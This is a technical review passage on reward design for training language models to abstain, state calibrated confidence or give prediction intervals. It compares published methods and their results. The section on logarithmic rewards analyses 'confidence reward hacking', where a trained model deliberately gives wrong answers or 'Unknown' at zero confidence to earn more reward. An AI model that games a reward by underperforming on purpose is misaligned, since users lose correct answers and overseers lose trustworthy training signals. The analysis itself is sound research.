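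The evidence for TIAR itself is weak. On AbstentionBench, a collection of unanswerable, outdated and ill-posed questions, it had a higher F1 than the ternary reward on 17 of 31 datasets. A method with no effect would score higher on at least that many about 36% of the time. According to the abstract, TIAR has the best F1 in five of six categories, but in the published results for one dataset per category, it is alone in first place on one dataset for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two for Qwen3-8B.

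Each result also comes from a single training run. On one dataset, accuracy was 54% without the adjustment, 37% with three-tenths of it, 56% with half and 55% with all of it. Differences between runs may well be larger than the effect of the method.

Gao and colleagues designed KARL to escape the abstention trap, and it moves the threshold. Abstaining earns +1 if no sampled answer in the group is correct; otherwise it earns −1, the same as a wrong answer.

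Suppose the model nearly always answers, and each answer is correct with probability p. In a group of eight, a lone abstention earns +1 only if the other seven answers are all wrong, which has probability (1 − p)⁷. Abstaining then has the higher expected reward when (1 − p)⁷ > p, which holds when p is below about 20%. The same calculation gives thresholds of 32% for groups of four and 13% for groups of sixteen. The experiments fit this only partly. Llama's abstention rate fell from 57% with groups of four to 41% with groups of eight, but was 42% with groups of sixteen.

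The threshold also rises as the model abstains more, because the model has fewer chances to answer correctly. When half of the samples are abstentions, the threshold is about 30%. The feedback that drives a collapse is therefore weaker but still present.

Gao and colleagues counter this by training in two stages. In the first stage, half of the questions use a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a group of wrong answers and abstentions has no effect on training. The other half use the new reward, which keeps the model abstaining some of the time. In the second stage, every question uses the new reward. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions.

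| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ternary reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| KARL, no plain reward in the first stage | 36.0% | 14.0% | 50.0% |
| KARL, only the plain reward in the first stage | 55.5% | 44.5% | 0% |
| KARL, first stage only | 50.6% | 31.4% | 18.0% |

When the first stage used only the plain reward, the model stopped abstaining, so the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce. This is the opposite of the collapse into always abstaining. Something similar happened when the starting model could already answer about 90% of the training questions. After training, it abstained on 0.5% of the test questions and got 51% wrong.

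KARL avoided abstention collapse at all three batch sizes tested, whereas the ternary reward quickly led to 100% abstention at a batch size of 64. But models trained with KARL gave more wrong answers as well as more correct ones. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, correct answers rose from 11.9% under the ternary reward to 26.3%, and wrong answers rose from 5.1% to 24.2%. If a correct answer scores +1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0, KARL is slightly better for Llama (26.0 against 23.4 points per hundred questions) but worse for Qwen (2.1 against 6.8).

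Both of these methods estimate difficulty during training. AWA-RL, introduced in *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), estimates it before training, for agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If a model trained without abstention solves a question with probability p, the reward for abstaining on it starts at 1 − p^γ. The "courage" factor γ is at most 1, and a lower value makes abstaining less attractive.

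The paper treats p^γ as the expected reward for answering, but a model that succeeds with probability p earns p on average. The model is therefore indifferent between answering and abstaining when p + p^γ = 1, which gives p = 50% for γ = 1, 38% for γ = 0.5 and about 25% for γ = 0.2. The paper's comparison would put the last of these at only 3%.

AWA-RL also adjusts the abstain reward when a batch contains more or fewer abstentions than expected, much like an acceptance budget. Suppose p is 0.25, γ is 0.2, and the agent abstains on 60% of a batch instead of the expected 30%. The abstain reward then drops from 0.24 to −0.29, which is below the reward for a wrong answer.

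| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Correct | Abstained | Correct share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, fixed abstain reward 0.05 | 0% | 99.9% | 0% |
| From scratch, AWA-RL with γ = 0.2 | 45.9% | 24.6% | 59.1% |
| After fine-tuning, abstain reward 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| After fine-tuning, fixed abstain reward 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| After fine-tuning, AWA-RL with γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |

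The first row shows that even a tiny abstain reward can cause a collapse in an agent that can't yet search well, because GRPO's scaling amplifies the reward in groups without a correct answer. After the agent was fine-tuned on 5,000 example searches, the fixed rewards no longer caused a collapse, so AWA-RL's benefit there is a better balance between correct answers and errors.

Changing the training data instead gave erratic results. When 30% of the questions were unanswerable, an agent trained from scratch abstained on 52% of the test questions, but one that had been fine-tuned abstained on only 2%.

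None of the three methods can restart learning once every sample abstains, so AWA-RL's batch penalty can prevent a total collapse but not reverse one.

For intervals, TIAR and AWA-RL could use the average reward of the sampled intervals in place of p. KARL's test would need more care, because a wide enough interval always contains the true value, which would make any question count as solvable. The designer could count only hits that are also narrow enough to receive more reward than an abstention.

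### A stated confidence instead of an abstain answer

A model that always answers can't collapse into silence. It can instead attach a confidence to each answer and leave it to the user to ignore answers with low confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train this with a method called RLCR. If z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

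$$R = z-(q-z)^2.$$

The squared gap is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule for probabilities. An answer that is correct with probability p has an expected reward of

$$p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2.$$

The derivative of the expected reward with respect to q is 2(p − q), so the best confidence is q = p, which gives an expected reward of p². This rises with p, so the model should give the answer most likely to be correct and state its true chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove both results.

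RLCR gives only a weak incentive to find a better answer on hard questions. Raising the probability of a correct answer, p, from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 to the expected reward under plain right-or-wrong grading but only 0.0075 under RLCR. In the experiments, this weaker incentive did little or no harm to accuracy.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some relevant paragraphs to make the answers to many questions uncertain. The table gives results on the original type of question and averages over six other datasets. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, measured in groups of answers with similar confidence.

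| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training on mathematics gave similar results. The RLCR model was about as accurate as the model rewarded only for correctness (72.7% against 72.9%), but its calibration error was lower (0.10 against 0.26). Most of the improvement in calibration comes from the reward. On HotpotQA, asking the correctness-only model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without that reasoning.

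Good calibration doesn't guarantee good abstention, which also requires the model to give its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. On HotpotQA, RLCR's confidence scores distinguished correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.69. Average answer-token probability from a model rewarded only for correctness did slightly better, at 0.72, although its calibration error was 0.36.

### Why a logarithmic reward can favour wrong answers

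The Brier score isn't the only proper rule. The logarithmic rule adds ln q for a correct answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Honest confidence is still best under it, but the best answer may not be. With a bonus of 1 for correctness, an honest answer earns

$$p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

A model can always earn a reward of almost 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence close to zero. The table, which includes a version of RLCR that counts the Brier term twice, shows when this earns more than an honest attempt.

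| Chance that the best answer is correct | RLCR | Brier term doubled | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 40% | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

Under the logarithmic reward, a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence has a higher expected reward whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct. A model that answers this way is perfectly calibrated on those questions but never correct. It effectively abstains, because a reader can't learn the right answer from "Paris, 0% confident".

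With a logarithmic penalty, a larger bonus for correctness reduces the problem but can't eliminate it. The penalty for a correct answer given with confidence q is −ln q, which grows without bound as q approaches zero. Even with a bonus of 5, abstaining is still better when the chance of being correct is below about 2%. With the Brier penalty, a bonus of 1 is enough to eliminate the problem because the penalty never exceeds 1.

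In July 2026, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave general conditions in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They call the problem confidence reward hacking. Let f(c) be the reward for a correct answer with stated confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. Their theorem requires that

$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1}=\frac{g'(c)}{c}\le 0 \quad\text{for all } c, \qquad f(0)\ge g(0),$$

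where the values at zero are limits. The equation makes honest confidence optimal, because it sets the derivative of pf(c) + (1 − p)g(c) to zero at c = p. The inequality makes f rise and g fall with confidence.

The condition at zero, that a correct answer given with zero confidence earns at least as much as a wrong one, removes the incentive to be wrong on purpose. When confidence is honest, expected reward changes with the probability p of being correct at a rate of f(p) − g(p). This rate is smallest at p = 0, so the condition ensures that it is never negative. RLCR only just meets the condition, because both rewards are 0 at zero confidence. Doubling the Brier term would violate it, because the correct answer would earn −1. The logarithmic rule also violates it, because the reward for a correct answer falls without limit as confidence approaches zero.

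Tan and colleagues tested these rewards by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on several datasets, without dividing advantages by the standard deviation. The table gives accuracy after training.

| Reward | HotpotQA | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 65.7% | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 32.3% |
| RLCR | 65.0% | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 31.2% |
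| Brier term doubled | 65.1% | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0% | 31.9% |
| Logarithmic | 64.7% | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0% | 27.5% |

On the modified version of HotpotQA, which lacks some of the relevant paragraphs, training with the logarithmic reward removed about two-thirds of the correct answers to easy questions and 90% of those to hard ones. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

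On ordinary HotpotQA, the same reward did almost no harm. The model could answer about 66% of those questions, just above the level at which answering honestly earns more reward than giving up. On hard BigMath questions, the incentive to give up was almost as strong as on DeepMath, but the model mostly kept trying. A model with an incentive to give up therefore won't necessarily learn to do so in training. Tan and colleagues note that Damani and colleagues had also tried rewards with this flaw and found no clear evidence of models giving up on practical datasets.

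Shrinking the logarithmic term to about a fifth of its size confines the incentive to confidences below 1/203. With this change, accuracy stayed close to that of correctness-only training. Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee good training, however. A model trained with a reward that met all of them and penalized confident errors especially heavily reached only 33% accuracy on easy DeepMath questions.

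### The repair proposed with the collapse law

To fix the collapse their law describes, Che and colleagues propose essentially the same reward as RLCR. The model must answer every question and report a confidence c. A user who wants a threshold of 80% then hides every answer with c below 0.8.

With an abstain answer, the training signal disappears as the model stops answering. With a Brier reward on the model's reported confidence c, the slope with respect to c is 2(p − c), where p is the probability that the answer is correct. If c has fallen to zero on a question that the model answers correctly 70% of the time, the slope is 1.4, its maximum for that question, and training pushes the confidence back up. In language-model experiments, training with the confidence report raised accuracy, calibration and the acceptance rate together.

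The argument assumes that the reported confidence can change smoothly. But a language model that writes "70%" chooses among discrete words, and the probability of writing a particular number can also shrink towards zero. If the model writes "0%" in every sample, all the samples get the same reward when their answers are equally right or wrong, so GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. Practical evidence for the repair therefore matters more than the argument from a smooth slope.

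Che and colleagues also show why some simpler repairs fail. An entropy bonus, which rewards varied answers, fades near total abstention just as the usual KL penalty does. Reversing the direction of the KL penalty would work better, because the reversed penalty grows without limit as the probability of answering approaches zero.

For a choice between answering and abstaining, the reversed penalty's pull is β(P₀ − P), where β is its strength, P is the probability of answering and P₀ is the starting value of P. Suppose P₀ is 88%, β is 0.01, and answering loses 2.85 points on average, as it does for a question with a 30% success rate and a penalty of 4.5 for a wrong answer. The pull toward answering then balances the reward's push toward abstaining when the model answers about 0.3% of the time. About 2% of groups of eight responses would still contain an answer, so learning would remain possible,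 but something else would have to get the model to answer its easy questions.

### Attaching a confidence to an interval

If RLCR treated a hit as a correct answer, its expected reward would be p², where p is the probability of a hit, so uselessly wide intervals would get the highest reward.

Replacing the correctness bonus with tightness creates another problem. Suppose the reward is the interval's tightness t for a hit and 0 for a miss, minus the Brier penalty for the model's stated chance of a hit. At zero confidence, a hit scores t − 1 and a miss scores 0. Since t is below 1 for any interval with nonzero width, a hit scores less than a miss, which violates the condition at zero.

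Suppose t is 1 − width/W for a fixed W. An interval with honest confidence p then has an expected reward of p(p − width/W). For a normal belief with a standard deviation of W/2, this is negative for every interval of positive width, so the best answer is a single point with a confidence of zero. Without the Brier penalty, the best answer was an interval with 37% coverage.

Multiplying the whole RLCR reward by t solves this. The expected reward becomes tp², stating the honest probability is still optimal for any given interval, and a single point earns at most zero. For a standard deviation of W/4, the best interval has a width of 0.56W and a 74% chance of containing the true value, compared with 0.44W and 62% for tightness alone. The designer would still have to choose W. This version would not work if tightness depended on the true value, as it does in BAGEN, because the honest probability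 would no longer be the best one to state.

### Stating the price of an error in the prompt

A user's tolerance for errors can vary, but a single fixed reward trains the model to use only one confidence threshold for answering. The prompt can state the threshold, and training can vary it from question to question. Wu and colleagues use this approach in behaviourally calibrated reinforcement learning. Pan and colleagues describe one version in which the user gives a risk score t between 0 and 1, and the reward is +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining. By Chow's rule, the model should answer when its chance of being correct exceeds t.

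Deducting t/(1 − t) for an error gives the same threshold, but at t = 0.99 the deduction is 99 points, which could dominate a batch of unscaled rewards. The version with 2t − 1 keeps every reward between −1 and 1.

Varying t, which sets the reward for abstaining, could also help prevent collapse. If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, answering earns 0.2 on average. At t = 0.2, abstaining earns −0.6, so the model should answer. At t = 0.9, abstaining earns 0.8, so it should abstain. Low values of t keep rewarding answers, which gives the model examples to learn from. This only works if the model takes the stated value of t into account. If it ignores t, and t is spread evenly from 0 to 1, abstaining earns 0 on average, the same as under the ternary reward.

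GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which makes it harder for the model to learn how much better or worse answering is than abstaining. The division removes the size of that difference in groups with a single answer and in groups with only wrong answers and abstentions. Subtracting the group's average without dividing is therefore the sensible choice.

There is a close link between this approach and a stated confidence. A model with confidence c should answer at every threshold below c and abstain at every threshold above it, so one number contains its decision at every price. Tan and colleagues show that averaging the scheme with 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t) over thresholds gives a confidence reward that can't be hacked. With weights of 2(1 − t), the average is

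$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-c)^2$$

for a correct answer and −c² for a wrong one. This is exactly RLCR's reward. RLCR in effect trains the model on every price at once, while a prompt with a price trains it on one at a time.

For intervals, the prompt could specify the nominal level, and the reward could use the Winkler score with the matching α. The prompt could also specify a penalty for abstaining, such as a loss of 40 minutes for the courier. The model should abstain whenever its best interval has an expected loss above 40 minutes. Training across several nominal levels would directly address GPT-4o-mini's tendency to give nearly the same interval at every level, though the losses at different levels would need a common scale.

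### Applying a threshold after training

The simplest way to avoid collapse is to train the model only to answer well and decide afterwards which answers to show. The confidence threshold for showing an answer can then be changed without retraining. However, the choice of which answers to show depends entirely on a separate confidence signal, such as a stated probability or a second model's prediction of whether an answer is correct.

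The published results allow a rough estimate of how well the confidence score would have to separate correct answers from wrong ones. To match KARL on Natural Questions, a threshold applied to the Llama model trained only for correctness would have to keep 76% of its correct answers but only 38% of its wrong ones. If the scores of correct and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal variance, this requires an AUROC of about 0.76.

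| Result to match | Correct answers kept | Wrong answers kept | AUROC needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ternary reward, Llama, Natural Questions | 62% | 26% | 0.75 |
| KARL, Llama, Natural Questions | 76% | 38% | 0.76 |
| KARL, Qwen, Natural Questions | 71% | 38% | 0.73 |
| AWA-RL after fine-tuning, search agent | 96% | 64% | 0.83 |

There are signals of roughly the quality that the first three rows need, at least on other datasets. In experiments by Damani and colleagues, the separate confidence model had an AUROC of 0.78 on mathematics and 0.66 on HotpotQA. On datasets unlike its training data, its AUROC fell to between 0.55 and 0.58, while that of RLCR's stated confidence was 0.60 to 0.68. A threshold could therefore match KARL on questions similar to the training data but would probably do worse on others.

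AWA-RL's result would be harder to match. A search agent can often detect that it has failed to find the evidence, which may make its errors easier to recognize. A direct test would be to apply a threshold to the same agent after training and compare the two at equal acceptance rates.

The abstention threshold also needs checking. RLCR had a calibration error of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets, so answers with a stated confidence of 80% could be correct much less than 80% of the time. Choosing the threshold on held-out questions avoids relying on stated confidence. Averaging several confidence estimates for the same answer also helped modestly in experiments by Damani and colleagues.

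Another approach rewards the ranking of confidences across questions. Tan and colleagues cite a method by Luo and colleagues that minimizes the error rate averaged over all possible acceptance rates. Lowering the acceptance rate removes the least confident answers first, so the score improves when wrong answers have lower confidence than right ones. The score depends only on the order of the confidences, so they need not be calibrated. For example, confidences of 90%, 80% and 70% score the same as 30%, 20% and 10%.

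Setting the abstention threshold after training is the remedy with the most direct evidence for intervals. Rubi and Katz set thresholds this way for both their learned gate and their width rule. The same procedure could work for a language model trained to give an interval for every question, with the threshold applied to the model's stated probability that the interval contains the true value.

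## Rewarding the whole predicted distribution or several interval terms at once

A model can also learn a full distribution over the possible answers, and a user can then take the distribution's 5% and 95% quantiles as a 90% interval. The same distribution gives an interval for every nominal level, so nobody has to choose the level before training.

### Scoring a group of sampled numbers

Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, obtain the distribution by repeated sampling. The language model answers the same question several times with a single number, and the spread of these numbers represents its uncertainty. Their distribution-aware reward (DAR) scores all K numbers p₁, …, p_K together against the true value y:

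$$R=-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}|p_k-y|+\frac{1}{2K^2}\sum_{k}\sum_{j}|p_k-p_j|.$$

The first term penalizes distance from the true value, and the second rewards distance between the samples. Together they give the negative of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a proper scoring rule for distributions. With the first term alone, the model would do best to give its median as every sample. A squared-error reward has the same flaw, but the model would repeat its mean instead.

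Training needs a separate reward for each sample, so DAR sets each one's reward to the group's score minus the score without it. Park, Chae and colleagues give an example in which the true value is 5 and the samples are 3, 4 and 8. The group's score is −2 + 1.11 = −0.89. The table extends their example with each sample's reward and GRPO advantage.

| Sample | Squared-error reward | Advantage | Group score without the sample | DAR reward | Advantage |
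|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −4 | +0.20 | −1.00 | 0.11 | −1.41 |
| 4 | −1 | +1.11 | −1.25 | 0.36 | +0.71 |
| 8 | −9 | −1.31 | −1.25 | 0.36 | +0.71 |

Under DAR, the sample furthest from the true value, 8, gets as much reward as the closest one because it is the only sample above the true value. The 3 adds little to what the 4 already contributes, so training makes the 3 less likely.

The CRPS is a weighted sum of Winkler scores. If S_α is the Winkler loss of the distribution's central interval at nominal level 1 − α, then

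$$\text{CRPS}=\int_0^1 \frac{\alpha}{2}\,S_\alpha\,d\alpha.$$

DAR therefore trains the intervals for every level at once, but it gives little weight to the high levels that users usually want (0.05 at 90%, compared with 0.25 at 50%). Suppose the true values are normally distributed and the model's distribution is half as wide as it should be. Its 90% intervals cover only 59% of the values. Its expected Winkler loss at the 90% level is 52% higher than that of a model with the correct width, but its expected CRPS is only 8% higher.

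A small group of samples also makes the best-scoring distribution too narrow. Park, Chae and colleagues note that the second term is too small on average, by a factor of (K − 1)/K. Under this bias, the best-scoring distribution is the honest one with a share 1/(2K) of the probability cut off at each end. Its 90% intervals cover 90% × (K − 1)/K of the values, or about 82% with the 12 samples they used. Dividing the sum in the second term by 2K(K − 1) instead of 2K² would remove this bias.

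### Results before and after the variance correction

Park, Chae and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to predict the running time and memory use of programs from their code, and three properties of molecules from a text notation for their structure. DAR gave more accurate predictions than SFT or a squared-error reward on all five datasets. On one molecular dataset, its root-mean-square error was 2.36, compared with 2.76 for SFT and 2.56 for the squared-error reward. A specialized model that uses 3D structure did better, with an error of 1.48.

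The error in 90% coverage, averaged over the five datasets, was 0.03 for DAR, 0.15 for SFT and 0.42 for squared error. Coverage can exceed 90% by at most 10 percentage points, so the 42-point error for squared error must come mostly from intervals that cover too little.

These figures were calculated after rescaling each model's spread, and they depend heavily on that correction. A well-calibrated model's typical error should be about as large as the standard deviation of its samples. On the three molecular datasets, DAR's typical error was roughly three to eight times that standard deviation. If the errors were normally distributed, the uncorrected 90% intervals would have covered only about 17% to 37% of the true values.

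The samples for running times show the same pattern. With DAR, the true value lay between the lowest and highest samples on 53.6% of questions, up from 37.7%. Twelve samples from a calibrated distribution would enclose the true value 11 times in 13, or 85% of the time.

DAR's advantage therefore lies more in how well the width of its intervals follows the difficulty of the question than in the raw width itself. Its spread tracked the size of the error best among the three methods, and rescaling can then correct the overall width. Rescaling can do little for the model trained on squared error, because its samples barely differed. On memory use, their standard deviation was 0.002 bytes, while the average error was about 30,000 bytes.

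DAR did not always improve CRPS, the score it was based on. On running times, SFT scored better, 0.307 against 0.339, because DAR's narrower distribution did badly on a few hard programs. Each training question has only one recorded answer, so the best policy on the training set is to repeat that answer with no spread. For this reason, Park, Chae and colleagues don't claim that DAR recovers the true distribution.

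### Mantic's mixture forecasts

The model can instead write down the distribution in a single response. The forecasting company Mantic does this for questions about whether an event will happen by a given date, as it explains in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026). Research agents collect information, and a language model then describes when the event might happen as a mixture of distributions, each for a different scenario. The model chooses the number of distributions, their parameters and their weights. The system uses this mixture to calculate the probability that the event will happen by the given date.

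A courier's model could similarly assign 85% probability to a normal delivery at about 30 minutes and 15% to a return to the depot at about two hours. A single interval would have to cover both outcomes or leave one out.

Mantic's reward is the Brier score of the probability that the predicted distribution gives at the question's date. Adding up these Brier scores over every possible date would give the CRPS, so Mantic's reward scores the distribution at only one point per question. Two very different mixtures earn the same reward if they give the same probability at that date. Only training on many questions with different dates can teach the model the right shape for the whole curve.

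Training on about 10,000 questions raised the open model gpt-oss-120b's score from 38.6 to 45.8 on a test set from the forecasting site Metaculus, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The trained model did marginally better than the best general models in the comparison. Without the research and the mixture tool, it gained only about 3 points, but Mantic removed both together, so the mixture's contribution is unknown. Mantic had also started training on numerical questions, such as economic indicators, but reported no results for them and no interval coverage.

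### Proper rules that train different forecasters

Mantic found training more stable with the Brier score than with the logarithmic score, possibly because the Brier score is bounded. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues compared five proper rules more systematically in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026). They trained gpt-oss-120b on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events and tested it on 965 others, changing only the reward between runs.

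Besides the logarithmic and Brier scores, they used the spherical score, which divides the probability p given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²). Of the other two rules, Beta(2,8) concentrates the penalty on low probabilities and Beta(8,8) concentrates it around 50%.

| Training reward | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
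| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

Every rule improved the forecasts, but Beta(8,8) barely improved calibration, probably because it penalizes errors much less when the true chance is far from 50%. Its penalty for reporting 60% when the true chance is 50% is more than 250 times its penalty for reporting 15% when the true chance is 5%, whereas the Brier score penalizes both errors equally. Only 28.5% of the test events happened, so many of the right forecasts are low probabilities, where Beta(8,8) gives almost no incentive to be accurate.

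The differences between the other four are small enough to be due to chance. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues ran the logarithmic and Brier rewards three times each. On average, the logarithmic reward had a slightly better Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662) and a lower calibration error (0.043 against 0.066), but its worst run had a higher calibration error than the best run with the Brier reward.

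All these forecasts are single probabilities, but the result also matters for intervals. If a proper scoring rule gives little weight to the part of the distribution that users care about, training may leave that part poorly calibrated. Training with the CRPS carries this risk for 90% and 95% intervals.

A proper reward can make calibration worse. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) report this in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, a study of win probabilities during American football games. They say it happens because the result of one game is a noisy target for a probability, and because training on it corrupts the model's written reasoning. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, similarly warns that such rewards can teach a model to rationalize the outcome.

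Singh and colleagues replaced the single outcome with the share of past games that teams won from similar positions. They also avoided training the reasoning, either by omitting it or by excluding its words from the update. A 7B model trained to answer directly then matched the betting market's calibration.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which can favour overly narrow intervals under the Winkler score, could cause a similar problem here. Suppose a team has a 70% chance of winning, and the model samples forecasts of 70% and 90%. If the team wins, the 90% forecast has the better Brier score by 0.08. If it loses, the 70% forecast is better by 0.32. The 70% forecast is therefore better by 0.04 on average, but in a group of two, the division makes both gaps count equally. Since the 90% forecast scores better in 70% of games, training drifts towards overconfidence.

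Mantic leaves out the division, as do Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, and both groups report better forecasts. Calibration can also improve when outcomes are noisy. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14B model on questions from a prediction market and report much better calibration. DAR keeps the division, so its designers don't have to rescale rewards for milliseconds and bytes, but training may no longer favour the honest distribution.

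### The six-part reward of TabCon

In *Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?*, Ye, Gong and colleagues (2026) reward the properties of intervals directly, using six terms. Their system, TabCon, produces confidence intervals rather than prediction intervals. These intervals are for a function, such as the courier's average delivery time to each address. The true average is unknown in real data, so they trained the system on simulated datasets.

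TabCon first estimates the function with TabPFN-v3, a network pretrained to make predictions from tables of data. Three further outputs, called heads, each predict a distribution for the error of that estimate. The global head learns from all the simulated data, and two specialist heads learn mainly from the kinds of data on which the global head's intervals cover too little or too much. All three heads learn through supervised training on likelihood and CRPS. Reinforcement learning then trains only a router, which mixes two of the three distributions for each dataset.

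| Term | What it rewards or penalizes | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Rewards intervals shorter than the global head's | Useless width |
| Interval score | Rewards a better Winkler score than the global head's, combined over several levels | Short intervals that miss by a long way |
| Coverage | Penalizes coverage outside a tolerance around the nominal level | Covering too little or too much |
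| Tails | Penalizes too many misses on either side | Lopsided intervals with the right total coverage |
| Under-coverage | Puts extra weight on the worst fifth of cases | A good average that hides badly covered datasets |
| Excess width | Penalizes intervals wider than the global head's by more than 0%, 3% or 25%, depending on the dataset's complexity | Buying coverage with unnecessary width |

The interval score already includes width, so the length term counts it twice, and the reward no longer favours intervals with the stated coverage. Suppose the global head is well calibrated, the errors are normally distributed and the router can set every bound freely. With the published formulas and weights, the first two terms alone would then favour "90%" intervals that cover only about 26% of the values, and the coverage terms have to counteract this bias.

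The under-coverage term discourages the router from accepting poor coverage on hard datasets to improve the average. The router must use the same mixture for every point in a dataset, so it can't treat hard points differently.

TabCon's 95% intervals had coverage of 95.3% to 96.5% on four benchmarks. TabPFN's prediction intervals covered the function 97.0% to 99.5% of the time but were 13% to 148% longer, as expected, because prediction intervals must also allow for the variation of individual outcomes. TabCon's coverage varied more across 13 individual datasets with real input variables, from 92% to 99%.

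The global head alone and the router after supervised training also had average coverage close to 95%. But on several of six selected types of data, their coverage was far too high or too low, and reinforcement learning brought it closer to the target. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward, because the reinforcement-learning stage also used 100,000 additional datasets and limited the mixture to two heads. Ye and colleagues did not remove the six reward terms one at a time, so we don't know which are necessary.

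### Costs compared with a direct interval reward

The simplest alternative is to have the model write two bounds and reward it with the negative Winkler score. The designer then sets only the nominal level, and the user gets the interval from one response.

DAR adds almost no computation to training, because GRPO already samples a group of answers and computing the reward took only 0.04% of each training step. But each prediction then needs many samples. Even for a perfectly calibrated model, the range between the lowest and highest samples reaches 90% coverage only with 19 samples or more. Park, Chae and colleagues used 32. Without reasoning, their model wrote about 7 tokens per answer, or 224 for all 32. With reasoning, it wrote about 2,600 per answer, or 83,000 for all 32, and its predictions for one molecular property were less accurate. A written mixture like Mantic's doesn't require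 this repeated sampling.

TabCon runs quickly after training, but its reward is hard to set up. Besides the six main weights, the designer has to choose weights for four nominal levels, tolerances for coverage and tails, and width allowances, which adds up to about two dozen numbers. Training adjusts further multipliers automatically. The method also needs simulated data with known true values, which a courier or a news forecaster doesn't have.

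Reinforcement learning may not be necessary when the true value is known and the model outputs numbers directly. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that, in that case, training directly on a proper scoring rule reaches the same optimum without sampling noise. For TabCon, this would mean minimizing the interval score by gradient descent, with some substitute for the step that drops one head.

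No published experiment compares DAR with a Winkler reward for written intervals. In the nearest test, the DAR study trained a separate numerical output with the quantile loss, from which the Winkler score is built. That output ranked programs and predicted molecular properties less accurately than DAR, but this is weak evidence about coverage or about a language model that writes its own bounds. The survey of forecasting agents calls for comparing proper-score training with a separate calibrator, using the same data and computing budget. That comparison would be especially useful for DAR, because its coverage results already depend on a correction after training.

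None of these methods has a natural way to abstain. DAR can only treat "I don't know" as an invalid answer, because its distance from the other samples is undefined. If a model predicts a distribution, an abstention threshold can be added after training. The system calculates the interval's expected Winkler loss from the distribution and withholds the interval when that loss is above the threshold. But a model whose distribution is too narrow will underestimate the loss and abstain too rarely.

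A separate estimate of the loss could help. *From Critic to Confidence* (Dhaliwal, Tadayon and colleagues, 2026) uses PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method that trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward. The reward falls as the error of a numerical answer grows, so the critic learns to predict how accurate the answer will be. In tests on carbohydrate estimates for meals and on product prices, the critic identified unreliable answers better than token probabilities or stated confidence did, although SFT produced smaller errors overall.

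A critic trained on negative Winkler losses would estimate the expected reward of an interval. Under Chow's rule, the system could then abstain whenever that estimate was below the abstain reward. Dhaliwal and colleagues tested only single-number answers, so whether a critic can judge intervals equally well is still unknown.
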